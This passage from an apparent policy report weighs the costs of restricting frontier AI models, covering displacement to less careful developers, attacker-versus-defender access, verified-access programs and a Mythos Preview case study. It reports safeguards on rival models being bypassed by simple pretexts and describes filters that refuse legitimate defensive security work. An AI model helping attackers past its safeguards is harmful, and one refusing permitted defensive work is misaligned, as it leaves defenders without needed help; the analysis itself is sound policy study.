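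Governments also weaken their own export controls. Between May 2025 and January 2026, the American government abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip again, and moved to allow sales of the H200 after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive. A planner who estimates only how soon thieves or rivals will get around a restriction will therefore overestimate how long it lasts. The estimate should also include a separate rate for the chance that whoever imposed the restriction will weaken it.

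Cooperation from allies mattered most for chipmaking machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits, and Japanese companies make other essential tools. Japan and the Netherlands brought in their own controls in 2023, a year after the United States. Chinese factories stocked up in the meantime, and China accounted for almost half of ASML's machine sales in early 2024. An agreement among AI developers would face the same problem if it gave rivals several months' notice.

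Unlike models, chips are physical objects that can be counted. In practice the counting has been poor, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government needs sellers to identify their customers to learn how buyers get around the rules. Still, stealing chips yields only the chips taken, while one stolen set of weights can be copied for everyone with the hardware to run it. Smuggled chips also lose value as newer ones appear, but stolen weights keep the abilities they had when they were stolen.

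These differences support Toner's view that chip controls are much better suited to a frontier target than to a fixed-capability one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the largest training run needs 10,000 H100-equivalents today and that this requirement grows fourfold every year. In three years it would be 640,000, close to the total that smugglers are thought to have brought into China through 2025. Suppose also that a dangerous ability first appears in today's 10,000-chip model, and that the number of chips needed to reproduce it falls by two-thirds every year. In three years that number would be about 370. When CNAS searched Chinese online marketplaces, the listings for individual graphics cards that gave a stock figure had an average of about 400 cards in stock.

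Running a model can take even fewer chips. Nathan Lambert estimated that a model of Mythos's size would need about a hundred high-end processors, and one Chinese seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Chip controls can still limit how many copies of such a model a country runs, which matters if its government wants to attack thousands of networks at once. But they offer little protection against a group that needs one copy for one attack.

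## Checking whether the capability moves to less careful developers

A restriction on an AI model can push its users to other developers, just as the chip controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei instead of Nvidia. *Displacement* is the movement of users, money or development from developers who restrict a capability to those who do not. The earlier calculations assumed that a misuser does about as much harm with a substitute as with the original, but the misuser may do more if the substitute has weaker safeguards.

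Critics of restriction argue that it leaves a dangerous capability in the world and only changes who supplies it. A careful developer filters dangerous requests, records what its customers do and bans those who misuse its models. In the critics' view, when that developer withdraws a model, people still want the capability, and another company sells or publishes an equivalent. That company may not take the same precautions, and nobody can recall published weights. Meanwhile, the careful developer loses customers, and with them the money and technical lead that made its caution matter. During the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5, Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* quoted Niels Provos, a former head of security teams at Google and Stripe, who said the policy was pushing companies around the world toward cheap, capable Chinese models.

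The objection combines four claims: users switch to models with weaker safeguards, revenue and skilled staff follow them, development moves to countries with looser rules, and careful developers lose the lead that gives them time to test and delay. Any of these can happen without the others, and the evidence for them varies widely.

### Calculating the net effect

Let d be the share of the restricted activity that moves to another developer, and let k be the harm done by each moved unit compared with the harm it did before. Then

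net reduction in harm = 1 − d·k.

Suppose a restriction covers activity that does 100 units of harm a year. If 40% of the activity moves and becomes twice as harmful, and the rest stops, the remaining harm is 40 × 2 = 80 units, a 20% reduction. The restriction increases total harm when d·k exceeds 1, where d is the share of activity that moves and k is the ratio of its harm after moving to its harm before.

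| Share that moves (d) | Relative harm (k) | Harm remaining (d·k) | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 | −20% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 20% |

k is higher when the less careful developer has weaker safeguards, and lower when its model is less capable. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had built working attacks in 12% of its attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Suppose, hypothetically, that a careful developer's model is as capable as Mythos and its filters stop nine out of ten malicious requests, while GLM-5.3 answers all of them. A thousand malicious requests would then produce 14 attacks with the careful developer's model and 120 with GLM-5.3, so k is about 8.6. Withdrawing the careful developer's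 model would increase the number of attacks if more than 12% of the requests moved to GLM-5.3. If the filters stop only half of the requests, k is about 1.7 and the threshold is 58%.

A developer with good filters takes a bigger risk by withdrawing its model than a developer with poor ones. But good filters also give misusers a reason to leave before any withdrawal, so few may be left to displace.

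In the formula, d should include only users who leave because of the restriction. Multiplying an average d by an average k can also give the wrong answer. Suppose organized gangs and amateurs each do half of the harm. The gangs move 70% of their activity, which becomes three times as harmful, while the amateurs move 10% of theirs, which becomes 1.5 times as harmful. The averages are 0.4 and 2.25, and multiplying them gives a 10% reduction in harm. In fact, the gangs' harm rises from 50 units to 105 and the amateurs' falls from 50 to 7.5, so total harm rises by 12.5%.

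### Do users switch?

Many users had moved to Chinese models before any careful developer withheld a model. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Between March 2025 and March 2026, total downloads of Chinese models rose from 97 million to 1.15 billion, while downloads of American models rose from 177 million to 723 million. Anthropic did not announce its limits on Mythos Preview until April 2026.

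Price was a stronger motive than restrictions. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reported that a million tokens of output (a token is roughly a word or part of one) cost $3.48 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 with Fable 5. Executives made the same point about price to Axios in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Mozilla's technology chief said that cheaper models could handle many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the cost.

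The usage figures are also weak evidence about dangerous abilities. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models handled about 60% of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of models, in July 2026, up from less than 10% a year earlier. But according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), the Chinese models among the nine most used in one week of November processed 111 trillion tokens, of which 103 trillion went through four models labeled "Flash", a name developers give to smaller and cheaper versions. Similarly, Lambert and Brand found that about three-quarters of downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are far too small to match GLM-5.3 at hacking. OpenRouter's figures also exclude requests that customers send directly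 to a developer, which is how many large companies buy American models.

The June suspension is a better test because access stopped suddenly. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an independent study of OpenRouter's traffic, found that Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% two weeks later, while Z.ai's GLM models reached 6.7%. It concluded that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

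The same data support a much smaller effect. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the suspension began, at a tenth of Fable 5's price, so some customers would have tried it even without the suspension. Anthropic's weekly traffic fell by only 5%, from 5.95 trillion tokens to 5.63 trillion, still more than in the week before Fable 5 came out. GLM's weekly traffic grew by about 1.9 trillion. Even if all the traffic Anthropic lost went to GLM, it would explain only a sixth of GLM's growth. If Anthropic would otherwise have kept its 20.7% share of a growing market, its loss was about a trillion tokens, or half of GLM's growth. Customers had had Fable 5 for only three days and had built little around it, so suspending a longer-established model might cause a larger loss.

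None of these figures separate misusers from other users, and the evidence on misusers is anecdotal. Axios reported that within days of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around its safeguards. Some legitimate users have also moved because of safeguards. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after the American models it tried refused to help, according to Axios.

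### How much weaker are the other developers' safeguards?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of developers. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, including testing, safety plans and openness about incidents.

| Developer | Country | Score (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | 2.01 |
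| Meta | US | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 |
| xAI | US | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 |

The scores measure developers' practices, so they can't be used directly as values of k. Anthropic's score is three times Z.ai's, but that doesn't mean a misuser who switches from Anthropic's models to Z.ai's becomes three times as harmful.

Tests of what models will help with give more direct evidence. In CAISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when the testers added a publicly known trick for getting around safeguards. But it refused none of 10 tasks that asked it to build an attack without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often, and in more detail, than the American models. Other Chinese models did worse. According to Just Security,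 one DeepSeek model never refused when CAISI's testers asked it to help with hacking and online fraud.

Later models were no stricter about helping with attacks. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block any of its attempts at their offensive tasks. AsiaOne reported that the security firm Irregular got the same result with GLM-5.3, and Anthropic found that fairly simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards.

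By these tests, k is well above 1 for an amateur whose questions about pathogens an American model would have refused to answer. It is closer to 1 for a skilled attacker who already disguises attacks as ordinary security work, since filters stop fewer of those requests. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can remove its safeguards, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

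### Do money, staff and development follow?

Investors responded to the suspension faster than customers did. Gordon reported that Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% on the first trading day after it, although the company launched GLM-5.2 at about the same time. According to CAISI, Z.ai's market value had grown from $7 billion in January to $65 billion in July, and it planned to raise more money by listing in Shanghai. Its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. Chinese developers had substantial traffic on OpenRouter by November, but Yicai Global noted that they still struggled to earn money from it because customers paid American companies for the most valuable work. So far, rivals have gained cheap capital more than they have taken sales from careful developers.

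Careful developers have lost some business because of their restraint. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. There is much less evidence on whether careful developers have lost staff. The June directive barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using its best models, which would have been a good reason to work elsewhere if it had lasted, but it was in force for only 19 days, too short a time for many people to change jobs.

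New development is more likely to start elsewhere than existing development is to move. Gordon quoted analysts who expected governments to consider models from outside the United States more seriously, including those from France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, and to fund their own. South Korea was already paying for a national competition to build Korean models. These plans take years and began before the suspension.

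A country's rules are also a poor guide to how careful its developers are. The European Union has some of the strictest AI laws, but the French developer Mistral came last in the *AI Safety Index*, and the three companies with failing grades were American, Chinese and European. China's rules mostly cover applications and content and do not require developers to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, according to *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on a study by SemiAnalysis. The study found published safety results for only nine of 857 releases by nine leading Chinese developers. Developers may have run tests and kept the results private, but outsiders have no way to check those safeguards and so should not rely on them.

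Restrictions on hardware may even raise k. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says several people at the AI conference in Shanghai claimed that American chip controls left Chinese developers with less computing power for safety tests. These people had an interest in saying so, and the report also describes the developers as treating safety mainly as legal compliance.

### Do careful developers lose the lead they need?

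A developer that is six months ahead can spend two months on testing and still release first, but if its lead shrinks to a month, it can't do both. Estimates of the American lead in 2026 were short enough for this to matter. David Sacks put it at six to nine months in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), and the US government's testers later put GLM-5.3 about four months behind in hacking.

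According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came close to dangerous thresholds, and some gave competitors' behavior as a reason. This is the best evidence for the claim that developers lose their lead by holding back, but it shows only that fear of falling behind weakens restraint. It doesn't show that any company has lost its lead by holding back.

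Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures cost so little, compared with the other factors that decide the race, that they could either help or hurt America's position. That is plausible for testing and paperwork. Withholding a flagship product for months costs more, although Anthropic kept selling its other models while it limited Mythos Preview. A delayed release also slows work on the next model only if the lost sales leave less to spend on it.

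Restrictions can also protect the lead, because rivals cannot train on the outputs of a model they cannot use. Fable 5 came with limits on using it to develop other advanced language models. Experts quoted by The Next Web (2026) thought these limits would make it very hard for Chinese developers to speed up their own work with it.

### Displacement in other fields

Economists have measured displacement for longer in climate policy. When one country charges its factories for their carbon emissions, some production moves to countries that do not. The *carbon leakage* rate is the rise in emissions elsewhere divided by the cut at home. This rate counts tons of carbon, so it already includes the effect of dirtier factories abroad and corresponds to d·k, not d alone.

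In a 2014 paper in *Ecological Economics*, Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion pooled 310 estimates of carbon leakage from 25 studies. Most fell between 5% and 25%, with an average of 14%, which leaves 86% of the domestic emissions cut as a net reduction. Most of these estimates come from economic models that forecast the effects of a policy. In a 2019 study of actual trade, Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no evidence that Europe's carbon market had pushed manufacturing abroad, though its prices were low and many factories got free permits. In a 2005 paper, Mustafa Babiker calculated leakage of up to 130% under some assumptions about how firms compete, so a carbon policy could in theory raise global emissions.

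The comparison with carbon leakage supports the expectation that displacement is partial, but its numbers are probably too low for AI. A steelmaker has to build a plant and ship heavy goods, while an OpenRouter customer can switch models by changing a line of code. A ton of carbon does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, which keeps k fairly close to 1, but the harm from a model depends on whether anything stops its user from misusing it.

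Crime prevention is a closer comparison in one way, because it deals with people who intend harm. In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and street lighting. Crime moved elsewhere in 26% of their observations, and in 27% it also fell in nearby places that the measure did not cover. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere was usually smaller than the reduction where the measure applied. Many of the offenders were opportunists who gave up when a crime got harder, like the amateurs who are part of the AI problem. The studies are less informative about a criminal group that can download a replacement model in an afternoon.

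### Three replies to the objection

Supporters of restriction reply that moving to a less careful developer takes skill and money that casual misusers lack. This is true of running a large model privately, which needs expensive processors, but much less true of using one through a website, which is cheap and open to anyone. Users of the hackers' forums got past GLM-5.2's safeguards just by claiming to be protecting their own company. A ransomware analyst told Axios that criminals who used to buy stolen accounts or purpose-built malicious models could now make their own tools with GLM-5.2. Skill still limits what they can do with the model. GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of Irregular's 13 long simulated attacks at least once, and a novice would struggle to finish the others. The supporters' argument is therefore stronger for complicated break-ins than for questions about biology, where the novice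 mostly needs an answer.

Another reply is that rivals can copy restraint. In the example above, if the developers that users move to adopted filters that halved k from 2 to 1, the net reduction would rise from 20% to 60%. There are some signs of copying. ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and that a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported that analysts thought Beijing might tighten its rules. But the model that Z.ai released after the hold still refused none of Irregular's attacks, so Z.ai copied only the delay. Companies also copy each other's laxity, as they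 did when they weakened their pause pledges.

The reply with the best evidence is that a later, weaker supplier still means delay. The formula treats k as constant, but k starts low and rises as rivals catch up. Suppose 40% of the activity moves and the rest stops, and k is 0.5 for the four months when the rival's model is clearly worse and 3 afterwards. If the original activity did 1 unit of harm a month, the moved activity does 0.2 a month at first and 1.2 later. Over a year it does 10.4 units instead of 12, or 13% less, even though the restriction increases harm in every month after the fourth. If the developer lifts the restriction after four months and the users who moved come back, the total falls to 8.8 units, or 27% less than with no restriction.

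This reply is weakest on the early value of k, because a rival can be far behind on average but nearly level on one ability. Kimi K3 was well behind the strongest American models at building attacks, but a few weeks later GLM-5.3 was only 2 percentage points behind Mythos in Anthropic's test. A developer that relies on the delay should keep testing rival models on the specific ability it is holding back, and decide in advance at what score it will reconsider.

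## Checking whether defenders are held back more than attackers

When a developer restricts a model, hospitals, software maintainers and security firms need a replacement just as misusers do, and they may find one later than attackers do. This problem, called access inversion, can cause a policy to hinder the people it was meant to protect.

### When a restriction favors attackers

In Commey's model, sophisticated adversaries find a substitute at a rate λ_S per year, and ordinary defenders at a rate λ_D. A group that finds one after T years has access from then on. If later years count for less, at a discount rate ρ, that access is worth e^(−ρT)/ρ discounted years. Averaging over all the possible values of T gives

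expected discounted access = (1/ρ) · λ/(λ + ρ).

The fraction λ/(λ + ρ) grows with λ, so a restriction gives attackers more discounted access than defenders exactly when attackers find substitutes faster (λ_S > λ_D), whatever the discount rate. Commey's baseline discount rate is 0.35, so a group with access from the first day has 1/0.35 ≈ 2.857 discounted years of access.

| Group | Rate of finding a substitute | Average wait | Discounted access under restriction | Access lost to the restriction |
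|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 2.088 years | 0.769 years |
| Ordinary defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 1.905 years | 0.952 years |

On average, the adversaries come out ahead by about 0.18 discounted years, or roughly two months. At these rates, the defenders still find a substitute first 42% of the time.

A planner may care more about who would gain most from release at a particular date. The probability that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), so release at that point adds, on average, that share of the model's usefulness to the group's capability. If the model is equally useful to both groups, release one year into Commey's baseline adds 0.50 units of capability for defenders and 0.39 for adversaries.

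The result reverses when defenders find substitutes sooner. Commey gives a case in which adversaries take five years on average to find a substitute (λ_S = 0.2) and defenders take eight months (λ_D = 1.5). After one year, release adds 0.82 units to the adversaries, almost four times the 0.22 it adds to the defenders. Adversaries can also gain more from release when they find substitutes sooner, if the model is more useful for attack than for defense. If λ_S is 2, λ_D is 0.5 and the model is five times as useful for attack, release adds 0.68 units to the adversaries and 0.61 to the defenders.

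### Who gets left out

Eligibility rules are the most visible burden on defenders. Anthropic began sharing Mythos Preview in April 2026 with a dozen large organizations and about 40 others that maintain critical software. Others spent the next two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). By June the company had admitted more than 200 companies and governments, while the United States alone has about 6,000 hospitals and 50,000 community water systems.

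Counting members understates the reach of such a program, because when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every hospital that installs the update is protected from it. But Microsoft cannot find a mistake in a hospital's own network settings, or in software that a water company commissioned 15 years ago. The organizations with the most problems of this kind are often the least able to apply. StateScoop described an Anthropic program, separate from the one that provides Mythos, that gives state and local governments credits to find and fix flaws, but the credits pay for the company's public models.

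Defenders outside the United States, such as a European bank or an Asian grid operator, also need a foreign government's cooperation to get Anthropic's least restricted access, because the company reviews applicants together with the US government. That access can end quickly, as the June directive showed.

### What the filters refuse

Public models may refuse defenders' legitimate work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models block most cybersecurity work and that the company is still trying to reduce mistaken blocks.

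The filters on Fable 5 show where those mistakes come from. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. The filters are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", which includes authorized break-in tests and building attacks to prove that a flaw is real. They are meant to allow benign work, such as incident response and taking malware apart to see how it works. Low-risk dual use falls in between, and the filters block a large fraction of it. Anthropic calls this overblocking a "safety margin", meaning that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. It set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

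An example with invented numbers shows how a wide margin hinders defenders. Suppose a model receives 10,000 security requests, 100 of them malicious. A loose filter that stops 80% of the malicious requests and 5% of the legitimate ones blocks 80 requests from attackers and 495 from defenders. A strict filter that stops 95% of the malicious requests and 20% of the legitimate ones blocks 95 from attackers and 1,980 from defenders. For each additional malicious request it stops, the strict filter blocks 99 more legitimate ones.

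Individual complaints are consistent with this. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reported that when it asked Claude Code to explain a malicious script that steals login tokens from AI coding tools, the request was blocked with a message pointing to Anthropic's verification program. In *Cyber blocks*, a post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a developer of security software complained that most prompts to Opus 4.8 failed. When the developer applied for verification, Anthropic referred them to Cursor, which had nothing to offer yet.

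The most serious case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Investigators needed to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the investigators turned to GLM-5.2. According to Commey, the intruder was mainly an internal OpenAI research model that the company was testing with reduced safeguards. The attacking system therefore had fewer restrictions than the models the defenders tried first. Commey cautions that nobody ran a controlled comparison, so the case does not show how much the refusals delayed the investigation.

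People rarely write about requests that go through, so accounts of refusals cannot give a refusal rate. Commey lists that rate and the time a defender needs to get a block lifted among the quantities nobody has measured.

### The Wassenaar control on intrusion software

Legal risk can hold defenders back even when no filter does, as an earlier attempt to control hacking tools shows. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 countries agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, and each country controls their export under its own laws. In December 2013 the members added "intrusion software" to the lists. European companies had been selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents, and the members wanted such sales to require a license.

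The definition of intrusion software covered software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then to extract or change data or make a program run instructions supplied from outside. The control applied to the systems that create, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it, but not to the software itself.

Security researchers objected that the definition covered their routine work. To prove that a flaw is serious, a researcher often writes a small program that defeats a protection and runs instructions supplied from outside. Tools for testing a company's defenses generate and deliver such programs. Emailing an explanation of the technique to a software maker in another country could count as exporting technology. The lists exempted information in the public domain, so a researcher could legally publish an attack where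 criminals could read it, but might need a license to report it privately to the company that could fix it.

The American version, which BIS proposed in May 2015, would have gone further. It would have required a license for exports to every country except Canada, and BIS would by default have refused licenses for products that included unknown flaws. Nearly all of the more than 260 comments on the proposal were critical. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses. That autumn HP stopped sponsoring a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications under Japan's version of the control. Researchers at the contest win prizes for showing flaws to the companies that can fix them.

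BIS withdrew the proposal, and the United States renegotiated the text. In December 2017 the members agreed that the technology controls would not apply to vulnerability disclosure or to responding to cyber incidents. They also narrowed the control on software to tools that command and control intrusion software. BIS's eventual rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement, and included an exception for most ordinary security work.

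The control did restrict some of the companies it targeted. Italy revoked the general export license of the spyware maker Hacking Team in 2016. But a government can license sales it approves of. Israel, which follows the Wassenaar lists without being a member, did this for the Pegasus spyware. Criminals do not apply for licenses. The researchers were the most likely to comply because they had lawyers and employers to worry about.

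A similar dispute arose over the June 2026 directive. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who had helped the American delegation renegotiate the Wassenaar text, read Amazon's findings and concluded that they concerned prompts for defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). She saw no way to fix the problem without making the model less useful to defenders. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter against the directive. Their organizer, Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, feared that American companies would stop building models that can do defensive research. The signatories stand to gain from access to the best tools, but the fear fits what happened after 2013, when HP pulled back before any American rule existed.

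### Verified access

Wassenaar's first text classified software by what it does, which doesn't distinguish an attack written for a test from one written for a crime. In their 2026 programs, Anthropic and OpenAI instead consider who is asking. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers that took effect on October 6. All three include the Mythos models, with filters that vary by tier.

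| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Target for a decision | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | Two days | No default limit |
| Red Team | Authorized break-in tests, building attacks | Organizations only | Two weeks, currently longer | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Authorized tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organizations only, reviewed with the US government | None | Up to 25 |

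The Defense tier addresses much of the complaint about small maintainers, since an individual needs only a paid account, a government-issued identity document, a description of the work and perhaps a live photograph. The higher tiers favor established firms. A testing company that belongs to a recognized industry body can qualify on its membership alone, while a smaller one needs a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates and a recent sample of its work. All tiers also require security measures to prevent account theft, which a poorly funded hospital may lack.

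Approval covers only work on an organization's own systems, so a security firm needs separate permission to use the models for clients. Many small hospitals rely on such firms for protection. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still have permitted requests refused.

OpenAI's Daybreak program asks for identification and a professional reason, but OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that these checks will not prevent all misuse. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), OpenAI released its strongest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, on November 5 to selected customers in a tier called Daybreak Red, and the rest of that tier will get access later. OpenAI is also adding a group for defenders of critical infrastructure.

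The number of people admitted is hard to establish. Anthropic's rules give review times and user limits but no count of applicants, admissions or rejections. The figure of more than 200 organizations dates from June and covers only the earlier Mythos program.

Open-source maintainers could ask for Mythos from April, but Anthropic did not open applications to security teams in general until October 6, 39 days after anyone could download GLM-5.3. Defenders could download GLM-5.3 too, though some would have needed expensive hardware or their employer's permission to run a Chinese model. Attackers probably had better access than small security teams without either during those weeks.

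Developers can also give defenders a model's results without giving them access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools in which Mythos 5 scans a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but the customer cannot ask it to write an attack. Anthropic (2026) also offered free scans to open-source projects from October, and SecurityBrief reported that OpenAI's free scanning had reached more than 1,000 such projects. This approach avoids most of the vetting, but a list of flaws could still help an attacker who scans someone else's open-source code. Overworked maintainers also still have to check and install the fixes.

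Scanning tools would not have helped Hugging Face, whose team had to work directly with an attacker's commands. For such emergencies, Commey suggests that operators of important systems keep a vetted model on their own machines, or that developers offer an emergency mode to responders whose identity they have already checked.

### The low-skill attackers

Supporters of restriction can accept everything above and reply that it leaves out amateurs, the people a restriction holds back most. Amateurs have no stolen weights, large computers or contacts who resell access. In Commey's terms, their rate of finding a substitute is close to zero, so release gives them nearly the whole capability.

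Suppose, with invented amounts of harm, that defenders with the model prevent 100 units a year and sophisticated attackers with it cause 100. At the one-year mark, under the baseline rates, release would be preventing 50 extra units a year and causing 39 extra, a net gain of 11. If amateurs with the model would do more than 11 units of harm a year, release makes things worse, even though the restriction favors sophisticated attackers over defenders.

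The same reasoning supports safeguards that experts can remove. In Commey's baseline, safeguards on an open-weight model deter 62% of amateur misuse and make the model 13% less useful to defenders. Without safeguards, amateur misuse causes 0.62 units of harm a year, so the safeguards prevent 0.38. Defenders lose about 0.20 of their 1.5 units of capability. If a unit of defensive capability prevents a unit of harm, the safeguards are worthwhile here, and would remain so until they made the model about a quarter less useful to defenders.

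That margin depends on the 62%, which is an assumption. Hackers got past GLM-5.2's safeguards by claiming they were protecting their own company, which takes no skill. If safeguards deter only 30% of amateur misuse, the break-even point falls to about 12%. That is just under the 13% loss Commey assumes, so the safeguards would do slightly more harm than good.

The reply is much stronger for help with pathogens, which few defenders need, than for help with hacking, where defenders need nearly the same abilities as attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that earlier programs for automatically finding software flaws were freely available and became standard defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they test. Restricting help with finding flaws therefore requires more evidence about amateurs than restricting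 advice about pathogens.

### What data would settle it

Neither λ_S nor λ_D has been measured. A fair comparison needs to start timing both groups at the same point and stop at comparable points, when a defender has installed protection and when an attacker has a working attack.

Developers already have much of the data on how restrictions affect defenders. They know when each organization applied, when it got an answer and when it first used the model, and they could publish those times by organization size, sector and country. They could also have security experts review a random sample of blocked requests and report how many were legitimate. Anthropic requires data retention for most members of its program, so it has the records for this review.

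Attackers do not report how long they waited, but investigators can note which model an intruder used and when a capability first appeared on criminal forums. A developer could also time hired testers as they try to obtain the restricted capability by any legal route except official approval. It could then compare their times with that of a small hospital's security team that starts the same day and uses the official route.

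The analysis has to include applicants who are still waiting. Suppose ten hospitals apply, six get access after four months on average, and four are still waiting after a year. Averaging only the successes gives a wait of four months. Dividing the total waiting time, 6 × 4 + 4 × 12 = 72 months, by the six successes gives 12 months, which is the right estimate of the average wait if hospitals get access at a constant rate.

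Small differences would be hard to detect. Researchers would need about 170 completed waits in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing Commey's baseline rates, 0.95 and 0.70, at the 5% significance level. If attackers found substitutes three times as fast as defenders, about 13 waits in each group would be enough. Even a small survey could therefore reveal, while there was still time to widen access, that a restriction was holding back defenders much more than attackers.

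## Testing the method on a real case: Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview is a good case for testing the method. The restriction had a clear starting date, a rival published a comparable model within five months, and Anthropic counted many of the flaws that defenders found in the meantime. But most of the evidence for the restriction's benefits comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that its decision worked.

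### The 143-day window

| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | 0 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits it to about 50 organizations |
| May 22 | 45 | Anthropic publishes the first results |
| June 2 | 56 | Anthropic announces about 150 more organizations |
| June 9 | 63 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 to selected defenders |
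| August 14 | 129 | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and holds back its weights |
| August 28 | 143 | Z.ai publishes the weights |

Project Glasswing gave the selected organizations the model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic committed $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #2*. The organizations added in June came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. They had at most 87 days before GLM-5.3 arrived, and less if they needed time to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

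If the window closed when Z.ai published the weights, it lasted 143 days, or 4.7 months. That is within the 4 to 7 months AISI measured for earlier open-weight models, and 25 days short of the 24 weeks Landolt and colleagues calculated. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted on June 2 that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. One company's release does not disprove a forecast about many, but a defender who planned on six months from then got only half that time.

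Access to the model also leaked earlier. In April, Bloomberg reported that a small group of people had used Mythos Preview without permission through an outside vendor's systems, and Anthropic said it was investigating. A leak of this kind was likely, since at the 1% monthly risk per organization assumed earlier for embargoes, 50 organizations would have only about a 9% chance of going 4.7 months without one. But unauthorized use of a model on Anthropic's computers is much less serious than theft of the weights, because Anthropic can cut off the users.

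Partial substitutes also appeared during the window. GLM-5.2, which anyone could download, came out in June. The same month, OpenAI improved its restricted security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which then beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios. The effectiveness of Anthropic's restriction therefore depended on OpenAI continuing to restrict its own model. Some attackers did not need a model of this class. In the week that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, researchers at the security company Dream reported an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents, according to Axios.

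### What defenders found and fixed

By May 22, Anthropic and the first 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which handles much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its main systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 alone. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual.

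The 10,000 figure is for flaws found, but finding a flaw makes people safer only once it is fixed. Anthropic reported in more detail on a separate effort, in which it ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Stage, as of May 22 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
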